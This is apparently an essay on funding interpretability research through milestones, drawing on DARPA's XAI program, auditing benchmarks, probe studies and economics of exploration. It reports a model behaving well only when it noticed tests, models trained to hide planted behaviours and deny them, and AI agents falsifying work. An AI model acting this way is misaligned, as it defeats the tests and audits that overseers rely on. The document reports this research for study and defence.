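There is no public sign that any team lost funding after an evaluation. Gunning's November 2017 update and Gunning and Aha's article, which came out after the first evaluation, list the same 11 technical teams. The record after 2019 is thinner, and DARPA could have reduced a team's budget or let a contract lapse without announcing it.

If all 11 teams lasted to the end, the evaluations probably didn't seriously threaten anyone's funding. If each team had faced even a 10% risk of losing its money at each of the first two evaluations, the chance of all 11 surviving both would have been only about 10% (0.9²² ≈ 0.10). All 11 may have done good work, though supporters of the DARPA model expect risky projects to fail fairly often.

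### Good management or ineffective milestones?

A supporter of milestone-driven funding could still count XAI as a success for the program manager. Azoulay and colleagues include changing milestones during the work in their description of how an ARPA program should run. XAI's managers did this after they found that a common test would fit few of the teams and that nobody could yet write software to predict what people would find helpful. If they had kept the original plan, 11 teams might have spent 30 months getting better at StarCraft.

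A skeptic could argue that the managers had to change the plan because nobody knew how to score explanations, and that the milestones did little after that. DARPA dropped the common problems, which would have let it compare the teams, and the computational model, which had the clearest test of success in the program because its predictions would have been right or wrong. The remaining duties were mostly to demonstrate something, report on it and deliver software, and an NSF institute with annual reports and site visits has similar duties.

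The skeptic is mostly right about using the milestones to decide whom to keep funding. A manager who can't tell which team is worst can't easily stop funding it. XAI's evaluators had to find out whether a person had understood something, and the answer depended on the person and the task, whereas CLARA's evaluators can check a proof whatever its subject.

But the schedule did affect how the teams worked. Every technical team had to include experts in both machine learning and user interface design, and had to keep testing its systems on people. The same psychologists advised all the teams. Eleven separate grants probably wouldn't have produced this arrangement. It didn't require a threat to cut funding, so a funder could copy it without copying go/no-go reviews.

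Most of the evidence for the program's success comes from people with a stake in it. Gunning and Turek managed XAI, Aha led its evaluation, and the 2021 retrospective was also written by people who had run or evaluated the program. Their admission about the computational model is credible because it doesn't flatter them. Their judgment that varied domains were an improvement on common problems deserves more caution, since the change also avoided a direct comparison that might have embarrassed some teams.

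DARPA could have run a smaller comparison without requiring all eleven teams to work on the same problem. Four teams had already chosen to work on answering questions about images, and the evaluator could have given those four the same pictures, questions and kind of participants.

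## Which interpretability goals can be scored in advance

DARPA's Explainable AI program tested explanations on people, but DARPA dropped the program's common tests. Researchers can test many interpretability methods on the network itself, and a milestone-driven program depends on such tests. These tests are better for some goals than for others, and leading researchers disagree about which goal to pursue.

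### The dispute between leading researchers

On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that progress had been disappointing. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, chooses a proxy task that tracks it in today's models, and measures progress by performance on that task. It tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is promising, and wants its work to be useful within about ten years.

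Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehavior. The misbehavior rate fell to 0% because the model had become better at noticing tests and behaving well during them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to noticing a test. After they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers' understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete, but it was enough to repair the test.

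Four days later Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published a personal defense of the ambitious goal, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao compares current methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values, which can easily mislead. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugger, which shows what the program is doing. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from current models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. In Gao's view, researchers make progress when they find a simpler explanation of a behavior and that explanation passes a stricter test. Gao gives no date for understanding a whole model and admits that it may be impossible.

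Anthropic's team has since moved in DeepMind's direction. It used to focus on a long-term plan to understand networks fully, but according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now favors research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read the written reasoning may miss more problems. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking".

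| | What counts as progress | How soon researchers would know |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Better results on a proxy task that tracks a safety problem | About two weeks for an early sign, up to ten years for the payoff |
| Gao | Simpler accounts of behavior that pass stricter tests | As soon as there is an account to test, but with no date for a whole model |
| Lindsey | Help with current safety work, such as finding the cause of an incident | Immediately, or in 6 to 18 months |

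Companies have products to release and incidents to explain, so they naturally prefer quick results. Their change of direction is therefore only weak evidence that the ambitious goal is out of reach. Nanda and colleagues still want some people to pursue it, and they agree with Gao that researchers easily fool themselves without objective tests. A government agency's decision depends heavily on whether the tests for each goal are good enough to tie funding to.

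### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The organizers know the flaw, so they can score the search. They may not be able to do this for a naturally occurring flaw, because it's possible that nobody knows it exists.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned this game into a standard test, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. Half the models learned the behavior from sample conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit its behavior, using a stronger method for half of them.

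An AI agent audited the models. It could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups and had an extra tool in most of them. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and another AI judged whether any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times per set-up, for a total of 896 audits in each set-up.

| What the agent could use | Audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
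| Chat, plus an AI helper that wrote many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus an AI helper that got the model to write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus an AI helper that wrote the openings of the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushed the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't look inside the model. Tools that did helped somewhat with the easier models. Among the easier models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the average success rate rose from 40% to 47%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

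An auditing game gives a program manager a meaningful score, but funding teams based on that score might mostly pay for clever prompting. This is fine if the agency only wants to find flaws in models. If it also wants to build up interpretability as a field, it would have to give extra credit for finding flaws that prompting misses.

A target also means little unless it specifies who plants the flaws and who searches for them. The best tool succeeded in 87% of audits on the easier document-trained models, but gave little improvement on conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, as the auditor. A team that promised a 60% success rate could meet its target two years later by switching to a better AI auditor, without improving its tools. It would be safer to pay for the margin over what the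 same auditor can do just by chatting with the model.

AuditBench is also a reason for some caution about proxy tasks. Because full audits require substantial resources, the researchers developed their tools with a quicker test of whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the behavior. Some tools that did well in tests of this kind didn't help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't tell evidence from noise, or failed to work out what the evidence meant.

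In an earlier game, the auditors received a dataset that included the documents used to plant the hidden goal. Nanda and colleagues admire that study but note that some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". The auditors who used this method found the right answer, but it might be useless on a real model.

### Probes and false alarms

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen bad case, such as a lie, a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

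Scores depend heavily on where the test cases come from. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports on probes trained on 80% of a set of examples of honesty and deception and tested on the other 20%. These scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten such sets. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five probes tested on deception unlike their training examples scored between 0.57 and 0.72. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of good cases, they caught only 2% to 8% of the bad ones. The studies differ in other ways, so unfamiliar cases may not explain the whole gap. Still, a contract that required 0.95 on "held-out cases" could be very easy or nearly impossible to fulfill, depending on who chose the cases.

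A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold meant to allow 2% false alarms, it caught 57% of the cases, and at 1% it caught 19%. If one task in 10,000 involved falsification, the 2% threshold would produce about 200 false alarms per 10,000 tasks and a 57% chance of catching the one real case, or about 350 false alarms for each case caught.

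The agents in that test ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of what the agents had done. So the probe could detect falsification without access to Gemini's internals. That could be very useful to an agency that can't get access to a company's model, though it wouldn't explain anything about how Gemini works.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), the researchers decided in advance that a monitor had to catch at least 80% of bad cases with false alarms limited to 5%, and again with a limit of 10%. The monitors failed in both main tests. Despite AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93, they caught only 64% and 72% of bad cases at the stricter limit and 74% and 78% at the looser one. In one test, a different threshold would have caught 81%, but with false alarms on 11.4% of good cases. Without a fixed rule, the researchers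 could easily have reported that as a success.

A pass mark like this is meaningful because it corresponds to a decision somebody has to make. A security office that can investigate 50 alarms a day can work out how many false alarms it can tolerate. But a strict go/no-go review might have ended a useful project. On new requests unlike the earlier ones, adding activations to information visible from outside the model raised the share caught from 62% to 71% at the stricter limit. A manager would want to know about that improvement as well as the failure.

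### Three ways to measure an explanation

Measures for the ambitious goal assess how well an account matches the network.

**Faithfulness** is usually tested on a circuit, the part of a network that researchers think carries out a particular behavior. They replace activations outside the circuit with averages and check whether the behavior persists. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, also swaps activations inside the circuit for ones from other inputs, wherever the researchers' explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. A circuit that includes the whole network would pass perfectly without explaining anything, so researchers also have to measure the circuit's size.

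**Reconstruction** is the standard measure for sparse autoencoders. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. They often report the share of performance recovered:

recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the model's normal prediction error, L_SAE is the error with the autoencoder in place, and L₀ is the error after they set the activations to zero. If these are 2, 2.5 and 12, the autoencoder recovers 95%.

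A score that compares an autoencoder with zeroing a layer can look excellent, but zeroing a layer can damage a model so badly that almost anything looks good in comparison. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a language model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. As a model gets better, small improvements in prediction take a great deal of computing, so a small increase in error can wipe out most of what it learned. Gao mostly agreed with Bushnaq and wanted a second score for how well people can explain each feature.

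**Description length** is the number of bits needed to write down an explanation and correct its mistakes. The idea is that people who understand something can describe it briefly. If a model adds numbers by a simple rule, the rule and a list of exceptions should take up much less space than the relevant part of the network. But storing each number in a network in 4 bits instead of 16 also shrinks it to a quarter of its size without making it easier to understand, so a short description is only useful if people can read it.

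Gao's team has made some progress on size and faithfulness. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model works out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the units that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the circuit left out other parts of the network. Gao's team can now explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and their circuits pass a slightly stricter test. However, Gao's team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 researchers studied an existing one.

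Gao also writes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures researchers can think of. This leaves plenty of room for improvement but makes it difficult to write a contract. If a manager chose one of these measures, every team would fail, and the manager couldn't tell which was closest to succeeding. A weaker measure would rank the teams but might reward the wrong work.

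### Did better scores produce better tools?

Research on sparse autoencoders is the best available test of whether interpretability goals can be scored in advance, since many groups spent years improving the same few scores. DeepMind's team worked on autoencoders for much of 2024 and found designs with lower reconstruction error. Nanda and colleagues now think they would have learned much faster by measuring performance on proxy tasks. They couldn't say what a lower but still considerable error meant, or how low it had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

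When DeepMind's team tried autoencoders on practical tasks, the results were mostly poor. The team had expected probes built from a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar cases better than ordinary probes, but they generally didn't. Autoencoders also did badly at removing knowledge from a model. In 2025, the team made them a lower priority. They were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signs that it recognizes a person's name, but reconstruction scores don't measure that.

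SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures, including practical tasks. Gains on the usual scores didn't reliably lead to better practical performance. One design was slightly worse on the usual scores but much better at keeping different concepts apart. A program that used those scores to end the lowest-ranked projects might have ended work on that design.

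Researchers may even have been reconstructing the wrong thing. They built sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence for such mixing and that people can understand most neurons directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons by the text that activated them and their effects on the output. These neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

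Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and it may be wrong. But if an agency had started a four-year program with reconstruction milestones in 2024, its teams would now be halfway through improving a tool while other researchers questioned whether the field needed it. A good program manager could change the milestones, but would have to admit that the original measure was a mistake.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

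The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 that paying for the measurable part of a job can make the work worse, because it draws effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test results will probably get better results, but the pupils may be worse off if teachers neglect curiosity and clear thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending m hours on raising a score and u hours on checking whether the explanation is right. The funder needs both, so let the value of the work be m × u. On a fixed salary, the researcher splits the time evenly, and the value is 20 × 20 = 400. With a large bonus for the score, the researcher spends 35 hours on raising it and 5 on checking the explanation. Time spent on the score rises by 75%, but the value falls to 35 × 5 = 175.

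Holmström and Milgrom found that a fixed salary can be the best arrangement when two kinds of work compete for time, the funder needs both but can measure only one, and the person will do some useful work without a bonus. Researchers on the ambitious goal seem to fit this description well. If the funder cares only about the score, the bonus is a good idea, because 35 hours are better than 20. A flaw detector comes closer to this case if its test resembles real use.

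"Unlearning" methods are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and developers check them by asking the model questions about the subject. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A team with a milestone for lowering the model's test score could have met it this way without realizing that the knowledge remained, because detecting it required looking inside the model.

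Peer-reviewed grants have the same problem, because researchers on a fixed grant still need publications to get the next one. Gao describes how this discourages rigor. A researcher who applies a stricter test to a circuit will probably get results that look no more impressive than earlier ones, so few people want to write that paper. Gao proposes that the field value rigor more. A funder could help by paying people specifically to test other people's explanations.

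Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing jobs so that some people do the easily measured work and others do the rest. In interpretability, this would mean leaving detector targets out of the contracts of people trying to explain how a network computes.

### Two illustrative schedules

The two 24-month schedules below are illustrative, and no agency has adopted them. The first is for a team building a detector of hidden flaws, and a separate team tests the detector.

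| Month | Test | Pass mark | How a team could pass without a useful detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Say which of 20 small models have a planted flaw, when half do | 15 right | Recognize side effects of the planting process |
| 12 | Name the flaws in 50 larger models | 15 percentage points better than the same AI auditor using only chat | Tune the tool to familiar kinds of flaw |
| 18 | Repeat the test with flaws planted by an undisclosed method | Keep two-thirds of the month-12 margin | Get lucky, if the new method resembles the old one |
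| 24 | Examine models in which developers have found real flaws and kept them secret | Find half the flaws | Make so many guesses that some are right, unless there is a limit |

A team guessing at random would get 15 or more right at month 6 only about 2% of the time. The margin at month 12 is smaller than the 22 points that AuditBench's best tool achieved, but an agency could ask for it on harder models. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, has similarly used planted flaws to test detectors in its TrojAI program.

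The last test is the most meaningful and the hardest to run. Developers may not have enough secret flaws to share, and false alarms are difficult to count because an unexpected alarm might be a mistake or might point to a flaw the developer missed. Tests with planted flaws are expensive because they require many models. To be 95% confident that a detector raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean models, testers would need to run it on about 300 clean models without a single alarm (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

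The second schedule is for a team that wants to explain how an open language model adds three-digit numbers, which it does correctly 95% of the time.

| Month | Test | Pass mark | Could a team pass without understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Find the parts of the network involved | Switching them off cuts accuracy to under 20% and barely affects other tasks | Yes, with an automatic search |
| 12 | Isolate a circuit | Less than 1% of the network keeps 90% of the accuracy when averages replace the rest | Yes, by automatically removing parts and keeping what works |
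| 18 | Write an explanation that lets an outsider predict the answers to 200 new sums, half of which the model gets wrong | The outsider beats a simple program trained on the model's past mistakes | Possibly, by listing patterns in the mistakes |
| 24 | Predict what happens after 50 changes inside the network, chosen by a separate team | 80% right, and better than predictions made without the explanation | Only with difficulty |

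The first-year pass marks look as precise as the detector's, but they are much less well justified. Nobody can say why a circuit should keep 90% of the accuracy rather than 80% or 99%, because no decision depends on the figure. The team could also use software to meet both marks without understanding how the model carries a digit.

The second-year tests are better because someone who understood the circuit could pass them, while others would find them difficult. For instance, the team might claim that one group of neurons tracks whether the last digits of the two numbers add up to more than nine. If so, forcing those neurons on during the sum 312 + 415 should change the answer from 727 to 737. If the answer is still 727, or becomes 900, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

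Passing all four tests would still leave most of the network unexplained. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that to be sure of the answer to even one question about a model, a researcher has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would change the answer. The commenter doubts that a person could ever do this, because large models contain so much detail. The 24-month team would have explained addition only in the cases that it and the testers thought of.

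### Predictions as milestones

Ambitious researchers can still accept milestones if the milestones are predictions. In Nanda and colleagues' approach, a project that aims at understanding can use any falsifiable prediction as its proxy task, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. They add that the prediction should be about the model's behavior, because a claim about features may only make sense to someone who already believes in the features.

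The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mathematical work on AI safety, has gone furthest in setting goals that can be scored in advance. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. ARC wants methods that estimate the average from the network's weights, without running it on sample inputs, and are at least as accurate for the same amount of computing. It has one for a simple type of network with random weights.

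A program manager could score this exactly by giving both methods the same computing time and comparing their errors. It also measures something that matters for safety. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million uses, testers would have to run it about three million times for a 95% chance of seeing this happen. A method that works from the weights might estimate the risk without seeing a failure. Winer thinks the work is easy to divide among academics, each taking a type of network or computation they know well, which would suit a program with many small teams.

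The work is still far from producing a useful tool. Training gives real models a complicated structure that random weights don't have, and people send them ordinary language, not random numbers. ARC lists both as unsolved parts of the plan, along with a mathematical definition of good behavior. In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's executive director calls the plan "an ambitious bet" and promises to concentrate on it for six months. A team could beat sampling on one type of network after another, and meet every milestone, without getting much closer to a tool that works on the models people use.

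The contract would also need a rule to stop teams from hiding sampling inside their methods, for example by running part of the network on random inputs. ARC tries to exclude this by requiring a "mechanistic" method, one that never assumes unseen behavior will resemble the behavior already observed. But Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", so a program manager would have to decide case by case whether a method counted.

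## Do review points discourage exploration

Milestones can change what researchers are willing to try. Supporters of go/no-go reviews think a deadline concentrates effort and exposes ideas that aren't working. Critics, including the computer scientists who objected to DARPA's reviews under Tony Tether, think researchers facing a deadline stick to what they already know how to do. This problem could arise even if an agency could measure everything it cared about, so it is separate from the one Holmström and Milgrom described.

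### When a first failure ends the project

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso models how a funder should pay someone to explore. A worker has two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The worker can use a known method, try a new one, or make little effort.

In an illustrative example, a known method works half the time, and a new method is either good and works 90% of the time, or bad and never works. The researcher thinks there is a 42% chance that the new method is good, so a first attempt has a 38% chance of success (0.42 × 0.9 ≈ 0.38). After one success, the researcher knows the method is good and expects it to work 90% of the time. After one failure, its chance of working next time drops to about 6%, so the researcher should go back to the known method.

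| | Expected successes, known method both times | Expected successes, new method first |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 | 0.38 + (0.38 × 0.9) + (0.62 × 0.5) = 1.03 |
| Funding ends after a first failure | 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 | 0.38 + (0.38 × 0.9) = 0.72 |

Adding a review changes the better choice from the new method to the known one. Both methods become less valuable when a failure ends the project, but the new method loses more value because it is more likely to fail at first, and a researcher who tries it was counting on the chance to switch back.

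The example also shows that the effect can be small. Let p be the known method's chance of success, q the new method's chance on the first attempt, and s its chance after one success. Without a review, the new method is worth trying if q is at least p/(1 + s − p), which is a simpler form of Manso's condition. If a first failure ends the funding, q has to be at least p(1 + p)/(1 + s). These thresholds are about 36% and 39% in the example, so the review changes the decision only for methods with q between them.

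If the project has a third period and the only review comes after the first, the new method again has more expected successes, 1.06 to 1.00, because a researcher who passes the review has two periods in which to use the discovery. A harsh review early in a long project may therefore discourage exploration less than the same review in a short one.

In Manso's model, the best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for an early success and a lot for two successes in a row. It also pays more for a failure followed by a success than for a success followed by a failure. It is designed this way because the funder can't see which method the researcher chose and has to infer it from the results. In the example, two successes are 1.37 times as likely with the new method as with the known one (0.342 against 0.25), so they are good evidence that the researcher explored. An early failure is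 only 1.24 times as likely (0.62 against 0.5). With a riskier method, an early failure can be better evidence of exploration than two successes, and the best contract then pays for it.

In the model, threatening to stop a project helps if the worker is mainly tempted to do nothing, because idle people fail even more often than explorers, but it makes things worse if the worker is mainly tempted to stick with the known method. I'd guess that most academics who win interpretability grants are more tempted by a safe paper than by idleness, but a program manager might know of exceptions.

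Exploration still needs evaluation, and the feedback must be prompt. If the researcher never learned whether the first attempt had worked, the best plan that included the new method would be to try each method once. That plan yields 0.88 expected successes, against 1.00 for using the known method twice, so the researcher would have no reason to try the new one. An agency could keep independent evaluators and fixed test dates, as DARPA did in its Explainable AI program, without making a funding decision at each test.

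People can still fear failure after being told that it is welcome. Manso describes how Bank of America used 25 branches to test new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of its experiments failed. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank wouldn't accept them if they failed too often.

### A lemonade stand with a deadline

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Manso and Florian Ederer tested the theory on 379 people at a Harvard laboratory. In the main experiment, each person ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing the location, price, color, and amounts of sugar and lemon. A letter from the previous manager recommended selling strong, expensive, green lemonade in the business district. The advice was decent, but the manager had never tried another location. The most profitable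 plan was to sell sweet, cheap, pink lemonade by the school, and a player who moved there without changing the recipe would do badly at first.

Ederer and Manso assigned people at random to five pay schemes:

| Pay | People | Choices outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of the profits from rounds 11–20 | 47 | 82% | 80% |
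| Half of the profits from rounds 11–20, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are too low | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat, plus severance pay if the game ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

Paying only for late profits worked best, as Manso's model predicts. A fixed wage let people explore without losing pay, but many did so carelessly. Only 55% kept careful notes of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those on the late-profit scheme. This suggests that researchers need more than freedom. A grant without milestones also needs some reward for eventual success, which in academia usually comes from reputation and the next grant.

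Adding the threat of an early end, the closest thing in the experiment to a go/no-go review, cut the share who found the best location from 80% to 45%. Severance pay seemed to undo more than half the damage, but that result is less certain. The percentages in the last column leave out people whose game ended early, who were 18% of the group without severance pay and 27% of the group with it. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location after round 10, the threat alone was still clearly harmful, but the benefit of severance pay was too small to distinguish from chance.

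The harm also depended on how much players had to earn to continue. They could earn enough by staying in the business district, and Ederer and Manso say that their prediction depends crucially on this. If players could have earned enough only at the school, the threat might have driven them to look for it. A milestone that a team can reach by refining an existing method is therefore more likely to discourage exploration than one that requires a new method. But even good teams may miss a very demanding milestone.

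Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the pay schemes caused the differences. But the sessions lasted about an hour, people earned $24 on average, and the experimenters had made sure that a better location existed. An interpretability researcher who leaves a familiar method may find nothing better. Researchers also don't usually receive a share of a project's profits, so a review threatens them less directly, through their jobs and reputations. According to the registry entry *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, researchers in Shanghai and Singapore are repeating the experiment, but they plan to test only the three schemes without a threat.

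### Scientists with a patient funder

The best-known evidence from actual research is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011). It compared investigators funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the charity at the free end of Fuchs's grid, with similar scientists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

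Hughes appointed investigators for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was fairly lenient at the first renewal. Those it dropped got about two more years of funding to wind down or find other support, much like the severance pay in the lemonade game. NIH gave shorter grants, tied them more closely to a proposed project, and was less lenient about renewals.

The economists compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes, weighting the prizewinners so that the two groups had similar records before the appointments. Afterward, the Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also changed the direction of their research more often, and published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work.

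The comparison is hard to interpret because Hughes tries to find scientists who are about to do something important, and its judges may have seen signs of this that don't show up in a publication record. If its investigators were merely better scientists, they should have had more hits and fewer flops. They had 35% more flops, but that is roughly in line with their 39% more papers. Their extra hits and changes of direction are more convincing evidence that they took bigger risks, though Hughes may have picked people who were already bolder than their peers.

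The study also can't isolate the effect of reviews. Hughes investigators had more money, longer terms, more freedom and gentler reviews, and any of these could have helped. Hughes still reviewed its investigators and dropped some of them, so the study compares patient reviewers with impatient ones. It can't show what would happen without reviews, or with the quarterly milestones of a program like CLARA.

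Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". That belief may be the hardest part for a government to copy. Hughes built its reputation over decades, whereas US agencies have recently ended many grants for reasons unrelated to research quality.

### What professors say they would do

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, avoided the selection problem by asking professors about hypothetical grants. They e-mailed 131,672 professors at about 150 major American research institutions between October 2022 and March 2023 and analyzed 4,175 replies. Each professor read about a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with the amount and length chosen at random. The professor then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would make possible.

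On average, doubling a grant's length raised the share of professors who chose "pursue riskier projects" by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error. But the effect was about seven points larger for tenured professors than for those without tenure. Someone who comes up for tenure in three years has to show results by then, whether the grant lasts four years or eight.

Doubling the grant length reduced the share who chose to work faster by about four percentage points. This somewhat supports the case for milestones, because it suggests that people with less time give speed a higher priority. Grant length made no clear difference to how many chose to make their work more accurate, so these results don't suggest that longer grants would lead researchers to check their explanations more thoroughly.

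Larger grants led professors to favor expanding their existing projects. Smaller grants seemed to lead them toward new directions, but Myers and Tham ran many comparisons, so this result could be due to chance. They estimate that realistic changes to a grant, of around 15% to 30%, would change the share of professors choosing any of these strategies by only one or two percentage points. Professors also cared much more about money than time, and on average would give up only about $50,000 of a grant for an extra year to spend it.

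Because Myers and Tham set the grant terms at random, the terms must have caused the differences in the answers. But professors might not do what they said they would, since the 53% who ticked a box marked "riskier projects" did so without committing to anything. Only 3.3% of the people contacted completed the survey, though they resembled the others in publications and grant funding. The imaginary grants also had no review points, so the survey only covers guaranteed money. A professor who might lose an eight-year grant after two years is in a different situation from one with a guaranteed two-year grant.

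I take the survey mainly as a warning against expecting too much from long awards alone. Doctoral students and postdocs do much of the research in interpretability, and they have even less job security than untenured professors. A five-year award to their supervisor won't make them more willing to take risks if they need a publication this year to get their next job.

### Stopping some projects to start others

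An agency can accept all of this and still want review points, because money saved on a failed project can pay for a new one. The agency may then explore more across its whole portfolio, even if each team explores less.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, make this argument about investors. (The economist is Ramana Nanda, not DeepMind's Neel Nanda.) An investor who promises to tolerate early failure gives up the option to stop funding a project. That option is worth most for the riskiest projects, which usually fail but occasionally succeed spectacularly, so such an investor will prefer safer ones. If all investors promise patience to attract entrepreneurs, nobody will fund the riskiest projects. The same reasoning could apply to a panel that knows it can't stop a grant for five years.

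Some evidence supports each side of this trade-off. In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang (2014) studied venture-backed companies that later went public. These companies were more innovative when their investors were more willing to keep funding struggling companies, especially where the risk of failure was high. But because the sample includes only companies that went public, it leaves out the ideas that patient investors refused to fund at the start, which are the ones that concern Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf.

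In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal records to study how its staff ended, shrank or extended projects. The staff responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that this kind of management, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make public research funding more productive. But they didn't measure whether knowing their projects might be cut made teams more timid.

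A hypothetical example shows how the two effects might balance. An agency has $20 million, and each project needs $1 million for an initial test and $4 million to finish. Safe projects always pass the test, while exploratory projects pass 20% of the time and aren't worth finishing if they fail. The share of teams that explore in the table is based on the lemonade players' choices in the first ten rounds. This is a crude substitute for data on researchers, but no better figure is available.

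| Policy | Share of teams that explore | Projects started | Exploratory projects started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish every project | 82% | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Stop projects that fail the test | 47% | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Stop them, but give each failed team $250,000 to wind down | 59% | 6.2 | 3.7 |

Without a cushion, the reviews deter so many teams that the agency starts fewer exploratory projects, even though it starts more projects in total. With a cushion, it starts more of both. The result depends heavily on the cost of the test. If the test cost $4 million and finishing cost $1 million, stopping would save very little, and the agency would start the most exploratory projects by finishing every project it started.

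The portfolio argument also assumes that the agency spends the savings on new exploratory work. A program manager who moves the money to the leading team may be making a good decision, but this doesn't make the portfolio more exploratory. And a doctoral student who loses a project doesn't benefit when someone at another university gains one.

### Quicker experiments in interpretability

None of these studies tested go/no-go reviews on AI researchers, so applying them to interpretability takes some guesswork. The most important difference between interpretability research and biology is speed. A biologist who breeds genetically altered mice might complete one or two serious attempts at an idea before an 18-month review. Researchers working at the pace DeepMind's interpretability team aims for, about two weeks per idea, could get a first look at more than thirty ideas in that time.

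A review discourages exploration much less when researchers have time for several attempts before it. In the earlier example, a researcher with only one attempt has a 50% chance of passing with the known method and a 38% chance with the new one. If there is time for four attempts and one success is enough, a researcher who uses only the known method passes 94% of the time, and one who tries the new method first and switches after a failure passes 92% of the time. With four attempts, exploring first lowers the chance of passing by less than two percentage points, compared with twelve when there is only one.

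Unlike a go/no-go review, which can end a project's funding, DeepMind's two-week checks let a researcher whose idea fails keep their job and start on another idea. An agency could copy this by funding a team for two years and expecting it to drop several ideas.

Review points work best when a quick experiment gives a clear answer. A team building a probe can soon see whether it catches more lies on unfamiliar cases, but a team studying what the basic units of a network are can run an experiment in an afternoon and still not know after a year whether its approach is right. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders even though it could run quick experiments.

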